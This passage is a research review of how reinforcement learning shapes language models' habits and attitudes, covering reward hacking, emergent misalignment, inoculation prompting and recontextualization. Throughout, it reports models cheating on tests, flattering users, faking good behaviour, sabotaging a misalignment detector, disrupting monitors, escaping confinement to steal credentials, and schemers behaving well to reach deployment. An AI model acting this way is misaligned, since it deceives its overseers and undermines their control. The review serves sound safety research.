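Training also stops favouring sound reasoning when nearly every answer is right. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and had the judge score rollouts during training. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses contained flawed reasoning. On those questions, flawed reasoning must have succeeded almost as often as sound reasoning. When all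 the rollouts in a group are correct, every advantage is zero, so training on that group does nothing to remove the flaws.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) addresses this by having another model grade the quality of correct solutions, including their redundant steps and local errors. Wrong solutions always get zero, so a model cannot earn reward for a concise wrong answer. The method restores reward differences between correct rollouts, but it adds a scorer that may have biases. Such a scorer can do harm, as in Singh and colleagues' pilot, where a step grader led to a collapse in accuracy.

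### Settling on one format

A model's choice of format affects which steps it writes and which mistakes it tends to make. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues found that a small model came to use the format of a single pretraining dataset almost exclusively. Models of different sizes settled on different formats after pretraining on the same mixture, so the format that dominates depends on the model as well as the data. A format can also become more common without leading to more reward, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code even under random rewards.

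Training setups often require a section of reasoning followed by an answer. In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a reward that also accepted responses that alternated between the two or contained only an answer. They tried this with six models, three training algorithms, and problems in mathematics, code and logic. In every run, the model ended up giving answers without written reasoning.

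Models trained with the strict format were more accurate than those given the free choice in 21 of 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.4% with the strict format and 85.5% with the free choice. The models given the free choice had therefore dropped reasoning that was often useful.

In another experiment, Sanyal and colleagues rewarded three nested formats, from a boxed answer to a full section of reasoning plus an answer. The full format satisfied all three requirements and earned the most, but the models learned the simplest format first. Giving the full format four times the reward of the simplest did not change the order. Sanyal and colleagues call this a principle of least resistance, but the ordinary training formula predicts much the same result. If a model uses one format 30% of the time and a second 1% of the time, and the second adds four times as much reward, the initial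 push is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21 toward the first format and 0.01 × 0.99 × 4 = 0.04 toward the second.

The move to answers without reasoning did more than amplify an inherited preference. It required a large departure from the starting model, so a strong penalty for drifting from a reference copy could prevent it. This move also qualifies the account of vestigial reasoning. In the loan test, the prompt asked for a step-by-step analysis and the model kept writing one, but when Sanyal and colleagues' reward made reasoning optional, models dropped it even where it helped. Whether a step survives training can therefore depend as much on the format developers require as on the step's usefulness.

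## Experiments on attitudes learned alongside rewarded behaviour

Reinforcement learning can strengthen attitudes as well as formats and useless steps. An attitude here means a tendency that appears across many tasks, such as a willingness to cheat or to flatter. If a model writes that it wants to pass the tests at any cost and then solves the problem honestly, training reinforces both the intention and the solution. Like other habits, an attitude can spread because it helped to earn the reward or only because it was present when the reward was earned. A model can also pick up an attitude by generalising from the behaviour that was rewarded. After learning to cheat at programming, it may start to act like an assistant that would cheat at anything.

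### A cheating model trained on honest answers

In 2025, a small group of AI safety researchers produced a cheating model from a training set that contained no cheating answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model's code had to give a wrong result in that case. In a system prompt, the researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this meant treating incorrect ones specially, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. With this prompt, the model cheated 28% of the time, as judged by another model.

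The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones and filtered out remaining cheats. They checked many answers by hand and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed, which left 146 answers. They trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, either with or without the original system prompt, and tested it on new problems of the same kind. The model trained with the prompt cheated less than before, while the model trained without it cheated significantly more.

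Much of the reasoning before the honest answers was less innocent than the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one of the tests as wrong in 20%. In one text, it noticed that a test gave the wrong value for the smallest of three numbers, considered building a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Such explicit cases were a minority, and of ten random rollouts, the researchers judged seven innocent, one borderline and two suspicious.

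The filter accepted only honest answers, so the intention to pass the tests did not help an answer get into the training set. It was inert at best, and the filter rejected any answer in which it led to cheating. The intention could still spread because the researchers sampled the answers with a prompt and removed it before training. When a model learns by imitation, the average push on a behaviour's raw score equals the behaviour's share of the examples minus the model's current rate. Suppose that GPT-4o-mini states this intention in 5% of its rollouts without the prompt. It appears in 32% of the examples, so the push is +0.27. If the model had written the examples without the prompt, the share would also have been about 5%, and the push about zero. The proof that inert tokens gain nothing on average applies only when the model samples text in the same way as it trains on it.

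The same explanation fits the results for three other models that the researchers trained on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. Since none of the examples cheat, the push against cheating is stronger in models that cheat more often. In every model, however, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it.

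These results also make it unlikely that the whole effect came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text with no visible sign of it. The researchers expected subliminal learning to work mainly between copies of the same model. It may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The researchers also reported that training on honest answers without the prompt produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating answers. As a reader pointed out, the ordinary training kept the prompt that encouraged cheating, so the model could learn to cheat only when told to. Training on cheating answers without the prompt is a fairer comparison, and it produced the most cheating of all.

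The experiment used supervised training on a small set of examples and covered only one programming task, along with a multiple-choice version of it. It also lacked a comparison in which the model trained only on the answers, without the written reasoning. That comparison would have shown whether the rise in cheating came from the honest code itself or, as seems more likely, from the written reasoning. The experiment therefore supports the claim that written plans can spread and that a model then tends to act on them, but it does not show that training reinforces motives the model never writes down.

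The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why deployed models cheat. Their more general concern is that if some other part of training makes a model reason more about cheating, the model may cheat more even when the grader catches every cheat.

### Broader misalignment after reward hacking

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers first observed it in models trained by imitation to write insecure code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking in reinforcement learning could also lead to it.

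Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe Anthropic's experiment in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic's researchers first told a model about ways to get credit for programming tasks without solving them, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described the methods. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks that came from Anthropic's own training and on which these methods worked. Finally, they tested the model on unrelated questions and situations.

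According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and fake good behaviour. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Subsequent RLHF helped only partly, as the model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

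Cheating earned reward in this study, but lying about goals and sabotaging a safety tool did not help with the programming tasks. Misalignment fell dramatically when the training prompt allowed cheating. When the prompt strictly forbade it, the model still learned to cheat and became more misaligned. The same cheats earned the same reward under both prompts, so reward alone cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the model inferred what kind of assistant it was from whether its cheating was permitted, since only cheating against instructions resembles the behaviour of a malicious assistant.

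Models can draw this kind of inference without any reward. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude, Anthropic's model, as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. Reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model, while documents that described Claude as never doing it lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the smaller models showed no increase. Realistic later training weakened the effects and removed nearly all of the most harmful behaviour.

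### Attempts to reproduce the result

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with openly available models. In the version with prompts, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, but broader misalignment appeared inconsistently. In the version with invented documents, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat. The table gives their rates of misaligned behaviour afterwards.

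| Model and seed | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first seed | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second seed | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first seed | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second seed | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Much of each average comes from one test. The 7B model also drifted towards misalignment in a control run where cheating was impossible, so it is hard to tell how much of its rise came from cheating. In two models, the invented documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not observed. Some of the attitude may therefore come from how the documents portray cheating. Golechha and colleagues also varied whether the prompt permitted or forbade cheating, and found a less clear effect than Anthropic did.

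Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, left out the documents and let two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, discover the cheats themselves. Both learned many ways to cheat and tried them on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both models scored near zero for misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

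They also tried to provoke misalignment by adding a prompt that called cheating unsafe and completely unacceptable. Cheating dropped briefly and then recovered, and broader misalignment barely changed. The models never mentioned the prompt in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it rather than defy it.

In this experiment, a readiness to cheat helped the models earn reward, and they learned little beyond it. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. The choice of models cannot fully explain this, because both became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. A commenter adds that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed and went unpublished, so the published results probably make the effect look more reliable than it is.

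*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic experiment in which a model expressed a different dangerous attitude in its reasoning, a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The researchers had trained the model, which was the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were open to cheating. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its confinement, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks.

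The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and misbehaviour offered no prospect of a high score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research, unlike in the 2025 study. A drive to satisfy the grader would have helped the model earn reward in the 80 environments, so this attitude was probably not incidental. The problem was that the model also acted on it in situations where doing so caused much more harm to others.

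### Inoculation prompting

The permission that Anthropic added to its training prompts is an example of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour in the training prompt and leave the request out when they use the model. Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested a harmless case, training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. This separated two features that always occurred together in the training answers, without changing the answers.

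Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising. In imitation learning, a Spanish word with a probability of 0.02 without the prompt gets a push of 0.98. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05, so training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The capitals are still surprising, so training still pushes the model to use them.

A further experiment by Tan and colleagues supports this account. They taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and that one named Alice writes in capitals. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations after this training, but not before it.

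The technique also worked on attitudes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of examples. One contained insecure code, another reward hacking, and the third only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers about tastes were harmless and the training used no rewards, so the models must have generalised from the tastes to misalignment. With the added line, they still learned the odd tastes.

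Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation in four supervised settings. In one, a small model learned to solve problems about common divisors from conversations in which the user had always proposed the right answer. The model learned to praise the user and confirm the answer before working it out. Because agreement was never wrong in these examples, nothing discouraged it, and the model also confirmed wrong answers. If the model had been rewarded for correct answers, agreeing would have helped, because it could have copied the user. Most training prompts that asserted the user was right, or told the model to behave as if the user was right, reduced this flattery, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task.

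The inoculation prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet some still protected it, which the reduced-surprise account does not easily explain. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training could weaken the protection.

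Simple prompts may not be enough to prevent misalignment when models learn realistic cheating. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* trained models on subtler programming shortcuts with plausible excuses. A general request to cheat made little difference to the resulting misalignment, but a long prompt adapted from the one used to generate the examples removed it entirely. A commenter pointed out that such a detailed prompt might reduce learning of every kind, which the experiment did not measure. Forbidding the cheats, as Anthropic had done, did not increase misalignment in supervised training.

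General prompts may work better in reinforcement learning than in supervised training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own cheats in response to the prompt, so the prompt usually makes those cheats likely. Supervised training examples may contain a kind of cheating that a general prompt would never have led the model to write.

### Attitudes that return under similar prompts

Inoculation can tie an attitude to a particular context instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. To inoculate the model, they added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. Most of the inoculated models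 rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they made the claim nearly every time when given the training prompt again. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the claim back.

Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues comes closer to reinforcement learning, because the model trained on its own text. They had GPT-4.1 write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, and then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When the prompt was used again in testing, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. Training on a model's own text also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. The misalignment was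 again inferred, since a wrong trivia answer given on request serves no hostile purpose.

Later experiments also found that some prompts can bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of it when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the inoculation and found that related prompts without the word still raised misalignment. The 2026 conference version of Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* replaces "suppress" in the subtitle with the more cautious "reduce".

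This weakness raises doubts about why inoculation works. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* points out that any fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can lead a model to show what it learned only when the prompt is present. Without the prompt, the unwanted attitude would then seem to disappear whether or not the prompt had permitted it, and wanted behaviour could weaken too. Varying the prompt's wording reduces this problem. But this effect cannot explain all the results, because Wichers and colleagues' irrelevant prompts protected much less well than relevant ones, and Tan and colleagues' closely matched placebo prompt did not protect against misalignment from insecure code.

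A possible improvement is to stop attaching the same prompt to every example. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) compares a version of this approach with uniform inoculation, using six families of prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait. The trait leaked less with the new version in all 36 comparisons, and clearly less in 33, but leakage remained substantial in some settings.

### Recontextualization

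Recontextualization reverses the procedure that produced a cheating model from honest answers. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained as if the prompt had permitted or invited it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that, with the scorer unchanged, this reduced four kinds of misbehaviour that faulty rewards had encouraged: writing for the evaluation criteria at the expense of quality, adapting code to incorrect tests, overwriting the evaluation code, and flattery. All four helped to earn the reward, so they were scorer preferences.

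The imitation formula shows why the direction matters. Suppose the model games the evaluation in 10% of rollouts under a discouraging prompt and 60% under a permissive one. Training on the discouraging-prompt rollouts with the permissive prompt substituted gives gaming a push of 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50, before counting the reward's opposing push towards gaming. Some of that reduction should carry over to other prompts, because the model uses much of the same computation under them.

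In an early report, the technique's developers tested this contrast on tasks with crude scoring rules, such as keyword counts. They sampled 50 answers per task from GPT-4.1-mini and trained it on the best-scoring ones. When they used the same prompt for sampling and training, gaming increased, even if that prompt discouraged it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt. A general invitation to overfit worked better than one that described the specific trick, whereas simple inoculation prompts had trouble with realistic cheating.

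The technique has drawbacks because it teaches a model to respond in ways that do not match its instructions. In some tests, the models became slightly worse at following instructions in general. They also misbehaved less often when researchers asked them to, which can be a problem for developers who need to study the misbehaviour.

In an early experiment, the developers used GRPO with a reward that favoured lies a weak lie detector missed, and recontextualization made the model lie less. They later attributed this drop to their way of calculating the clipping ratio, which had excluded many rollouts from the updates. Random prompts reduced lying about as much, so the change from honest to permissive instructions did not explain it. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training reduced it only to 6.0%.

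## Whether drift in style predicts drift in goals

Language models pick up phrases that nobody meant to teach them, and some AI safety writers infer that models will pick up unintended goals in the same way. A goal here is an outcome that a model's choices tend to bring about in many situations, such as a high score or continued access to a computer. If the inference is sound, a change in a model's wording is a warning about its goals, which are much harder to observe.

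### From goblins to paperclips

A forum post from May 2026 bases the argument on OpenAI's goblins, comparing them to philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. The post defends only the modest part of that story, in which a system learns a shortcut from a narrow reward and then uses it where the reward never applied. ChatGPT's creature words spread this way, and the post notes that this required no planning or superhuman intelligence, only a reward and shared weights. OpenAI likewise warns that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that learned behaviours "stay neatly scoped" to the condition that produced them.

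According to the post, people noticed the goblins because the habit involved a single noun, which a text search can find. A change in how often a model uses a tool, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, would be harder to spot. A change in goals could be harder still, since a goal may affect behaviour only when there is an opportunity to pursue it.

But the reward probably favoured creature words, so the goblins are a poor example of a habit strengthened without contributing to the reward. They are better evidence that a rewarded habit can spread. The post also concedes that the catastrophic version of Bostrom's story needs autonomous goals, planning and pressure to acquire resources, and a habit of mentioning goblins involves none of these.

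In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner gave a more general reason to expect unearned goals, under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". Turner describes reward as something that strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than something a trained system wants. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and reach for it. The robot may also learn that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, but it has no reason to seize the button if thoughts about the button never contributed to a reward. By the same logic, an unwanted motive could grow stronger because it happened to produce a good answer. Turner counts the experiment in which training on honest answers made a model cheat more as a success for this view.

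Turner corrected part of the argument in a note added in November 2022, writing that this kind of training does not generally reinforce the computations behind a reward, but makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A commenter on the cheating experiment pointed out that an update makes the written text more likely through whatever change in the weights does so most easily, which may not involve the computation that originally produced the text. Training therefore strengthens the sentence if a model writes that it must pass the tests, but if the same motive stays unwritten behind an honest answer, training may strengthen the answer without changing the motive.

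### How hard training pushes on a goal

A verbal tic barely affects reward, so chance can make it much more or less common. A goal that changes what the model does usually changes the reward too. Suppose a model adopts an unhelpful goal at the start of 10% of its rollouts, and this lowers its chance of success from 60% to 50%. By the formula used earlier for "Wait", the average push on the goal is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.009, or about −0.018 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts, the typical chance push on a feature this common is about 0.009, and a useless "Hmm" in 10% of rollouts would receive only this chance push. The push against the goal is therefore about twice the noise after one update and, if the frequencies stay roughly constant, about 20 times the accumulated noise after 100.

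A goal that never affects what the model writes during training gets even less direct reinforcement than the "Hmm". Training changes the weights according to how they affect the probabilities of the written tokens. If strengthening the goal would leave all of those probabilities unchanged, no rollout directly strengthens or weakens it, whether the rollout succeeds or fails. If such a goal grows, chance is a poor explanation, although updates to other behaviour could still change the goal through shared weights.

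This leaves goals that affect actions but not the training reward. Suppose a programming model tends to keep copies of any passwords it comes across. If the training tasks score only whether the code works, this tendency doesn't lower the reward any more than a stylistic tic does. Yet it could do serious harm once the model has access to real accounts. The objection that training removes goals that lower the reward therefore doesn't apply here, but we still need to explain why the tendency would become common. That would require chance, shared weights, a bundled choice or a biased training rule.

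*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model in training explores motives as well as actions. Several motives can produce the same working code, so the reward does little to determine which one the model learns. According to the post, this is both a danger and an opportunity, because developers might be able to steer a model's motives without lowering its reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that strategies the model explores early tend to increase their lead over the others. The motive that wins may therefore depend on where training started.

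Developers also notice and correct problems, but the goblin habit is mixed evidence of how well this works. OpenAI traced its cause too late to keep it out of GPT-5.5. Developers might catch sabotage or deception sooner, because they deliberately test for those and had no reason to test for goblins.

### Selection by consequences

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) offers a way to organize these arguments. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A pattern's influence depends on how much it changes the probabilities of actions, and in how many contexts. One rough way to measure this is to disable the pattern and see how much the probabilities change.

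The model uses two factors to predict which patterns will have influence after training. The first is selection, which is how much the behaviour a pattern produces causes that pattern to gain influence. The second is "implicit priors", which cover everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, including what the AI learned in pretraining and any bias towards simple computations. Mallen compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a starting probability.

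To estimate which motives training selects for, Mallen draws a causal graph for a programming agent whose reward combines passed tests with a grader's score. Training strengthens a motive if pursuing it raises the reward. For example, a model's motive might be to get a high number in the reward log. Training strengthens this motive if the model's best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, but editing the log doesn't strengthen it if the edit leaves the reward used in training unchanged.

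Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this graph:

- **Fitness-seekers** want reward itself, or something close to it, such as influence over how the deployed model behaves.
- **Schemers** want something else, such as paperclips in the distant future, and seek deployment as a means to it.
- **Kludges** are patchworks of narrower drives that together earn full reward, for example one drive for each type of grader.

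Hitchhiking goals have no category of their own. They don't help to earn reward, so selection doesn't favour them, and it removes them only if they lower reward. They enter through the priors or through quirks of the training algorithm. Mallen leaves these quirks out of the basic graph but says a fuller one could include them.

The schemer is a partial exception. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants postage stamps would both behave well in training in order to reach deployment. Training rewards that plan whatever goal it serves, so the goal is reinforced along with the plan, much as exclamation marks are reinforced along with a brisk style. An arbitrary goal could become established this way, but only if the model plans well beyond the current task, and a verbal tic is no evidence that it does.

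Mallen does not expect training to find the best-rewarded motives every time. Many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. The outcome may also depend heavily on what happened earlier in training. A model that is caught attempting a trick a few times early on may never attempt a subtler version that would have worked.

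Testing before release adds another round of selection. Developers can expose a model that cares only about reward by offering it high reward for doing something harmful. A schemer is more likely to pass, because it wants to be deployed. Developers who train against something close to their own tests may also make a model better at recognizing when it is being tested, which Mallen thinks happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This problem doesn't arise with the goblin tic, because the tic gives a model no reason to hide it.

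In 2026 Mallen added that the account leaves out reflection, in which a model reasons about its own aims, and that reflection might be the main influence on AI motives.

### When a general goal beats local skills

*Physics of RL*, another 2026 forum post, uses a toy model to ask when training would produce a model that reasons about reward. It divides rollouts into those in which the model thinks about how to earn reward and those in which it simply works on the task. If the first kind makes up a share p of the total, then

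> expected reward = p × (success rate when thinking about reward) + (1 − p) × (success rate otherwise)

The push towards thinking about reward is then p × (1 − p) × the difference between the two success rates, the same form as the push on "Wait". Suppose the model thinks about reward in one rollout in 1,000, and succeeds 60% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. The push is about 0.0002, while the push on ordinary skill at the task is 0.999 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24. With only one kind of task, the model masters the task long before thinking about reward becomes common, and thinking about reward then no longer improves its success rate.

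Now suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task. Skill at one kind doesn't help with the others, but the habit of thinking about reward carries over to all of them. The pushes towards the habit add up to about 0.2, nearly as large as the push on each separate skill. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more kinds of task training must cover before the habit can outcompete the separate skills. In the post, the number of kinds needed, plotted against the habit's starting frequency, is close to a straight line when both are on logarithmic scales.

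A useless tic does not affect the success rate, so training on more kinds of task adds nothing to the average push toward it and helps cancel out chance associations. More varied training should therefore weaken tics that spread by chance and strengthen reward-seeking. If the toy model is right, a developer who sees fewer tics after broadening the training tasks should not conclude that the model's goals are safer.

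The result depends on assuming that thinking about reward helps from the beginning and carries over better than ordinary skills. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes measuring these quantities in small language models.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that their models' scores did not improve evenly across tasks with something to exploit, and they argue that a general drive for reward would have improved them fairly evenly. In a maze task, a model could search the computer's files for the program that calculated the reward. It exploited the program the few times it found it, but it often didn't look very hard. Nearly all of their training tasks involved programming, which may have been too little variety to produce a general drive. Anthropic's later model, trained on 80 production environments, did develop a strong drive for high scores. This contrast fits the toy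 model, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in much more than the variety of tasks.

### Style as a clue to character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the best reason to think that style can sometimes predict goals. In its account, a language model learns to imitate a huge range of characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It predicts that each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. This would explain why training a model to slip security holes into code can cause emergent misalignment, since someone who does that is more likely to be malicious.

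Vocabulary can have a similar effect. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the 19th century. Tan and colleagues' examples of odd tastes were just as harmless in themselves, but they led to broader misalignment.

If this account is right, the meaning of a tic matters more than its frequency. Mentioning goblins suggests a playful character and should not predict sabotage. A growing habit of writing "let's cheat" would be a worse sign, but still an unreliable one. Yudelson and Ivanov often saw GPT-OSS announce that it was about to cheat and never saw Kimi do so, yet both models cheated and neither became broadly misaligned.

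Evidence from o3, the model with the strangest known vocabulary, suggests the same thing. *Metagaming*, an OpenAI study quoted in a comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, examined versions of o3. It found misaligned actions, but no case in which the model took on a misaligned persona like those in the research on emergent misalignment.

Behaviour can also change while style stays the same. Golechha and colleagues found that a penalty for drifting from the starting model led some models to cheat while their reasoning still described an honest attempt at the problem. Broader misalignment was more common without the penalty, when the models reasoned openly about cheating.

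Even a model's explicit statement of a goal may reflect stories in its training data. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about hiding its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training rewarded this goal. The model more likely supplied the goal that fictional AIs usually have.

Drift in a model's choices is harder to dismiss than drift in its style. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave both results about equal probability. Later training evidently created preferences that affected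 the model's output even when it was writing the user's words.

### A tic and an attitude under the same test

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly compare a tic with more serious habits. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, shorten their reasoning, flatter users or cheat at programming. For each model, they paired each behaviour with 15 training prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how far each behaviour spread to other prompts.

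A behaviour stayed more closely tied to its training prompt when that prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default persona. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often two of the behaviours appeared after training with "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt close to the default.

| Model | Behaviour | With the training prompt | With other prompts |
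|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Cheating | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cheating | 87.9% | 87.1% |

Cheating spread at least as readily as the goblin habit. Some of the measured cheating may have been honest mistakes, because the test counted any program that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones as cheating.

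In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, and then taught it flattery with one. The difference in flattery rates between that prompt and others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4, so learning the tic had made an unrelated attitude spread more widely. But these models learned each behaviour by imitating examples, so the results concern how a habit spreads once someone teaches it. They don't show that a model will acquire a goal that nobody taught or rewarded.

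Zhao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a grader that the model could fool. With ordinary GRPO, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses to the training prompt and 53.6% of responses to a prompt that forbade cheating. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's default persona cut cheating to 0.2% or less with every prompt and kept most of the gain in accuracy. They suspect that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating, so training had little of it to reinforce.

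The persona account may also become less complete as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues describe how a model trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters would need to have the goal of keeping users engaged, so studying their style or personality would not reveal it. They think much heavier training could make such cases more likely, but they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded substantially.

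### Observations that would separate the accounts

Researchers could train ten copies of one model with different seeds and save each copy at regular intervals. At every stage, they would count a neutral tic and measure an attitude through the model's actions, since its statements may only repeat familiar stories. The accounts predict different patterns:

| Main cause of the attitude | Across seeds | During training | What should change it |
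|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Unrelated to the tic | No shared timing | Larger batches |
| Selection by consequences | Similar in most runs, whatever the tic does | Grows once the model finds actions that pay | A different reward |
| A change of persona | Rises with tics that suit the persona | Grows along with those tics | A prompt that gives the behaviour an innocent meaning |
| General reward-seeking | More common in runs with varied tasks | Grows as the habit carries over between tasks | Fewer kinds of exploitable task |

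With only ten runs, the correlation between the tic and the attitude would have to be strong, above about 0.63, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers would also need to choose the phrase in advance, because if they checked 20 unrelated phrases, about one would reach significance by chance.

Shared timing would not establish that drift in style predicts drift in goals either. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, attempts to sabotage safety work began at about the same point in training as reward hacking. This suggests a broad change in the model, but the hacking earned reward, so the result doesn't show whether an unrewarded stylistic tic would also predict such a change.

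A more direct test would be to teach one copy of the model only the tic and remove the tic from another copy's training data. If the attitude developed equally in both, the tic was at most a symptom of it. Repeating the test with a different starting model would show whether the link between the tic and the attitude was specific to the first model. Training more copies on random rewards would show whether the attitude can grow when it has no effect on reward.

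Even a consistent change in behaviour can occur without a change in goals. Mallen points out that a well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to hard-code an answer might come to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. If researchers convinced the model otherwise and it stopped hard-coding answers, training would have changed its beliefs about the task but not its goal.
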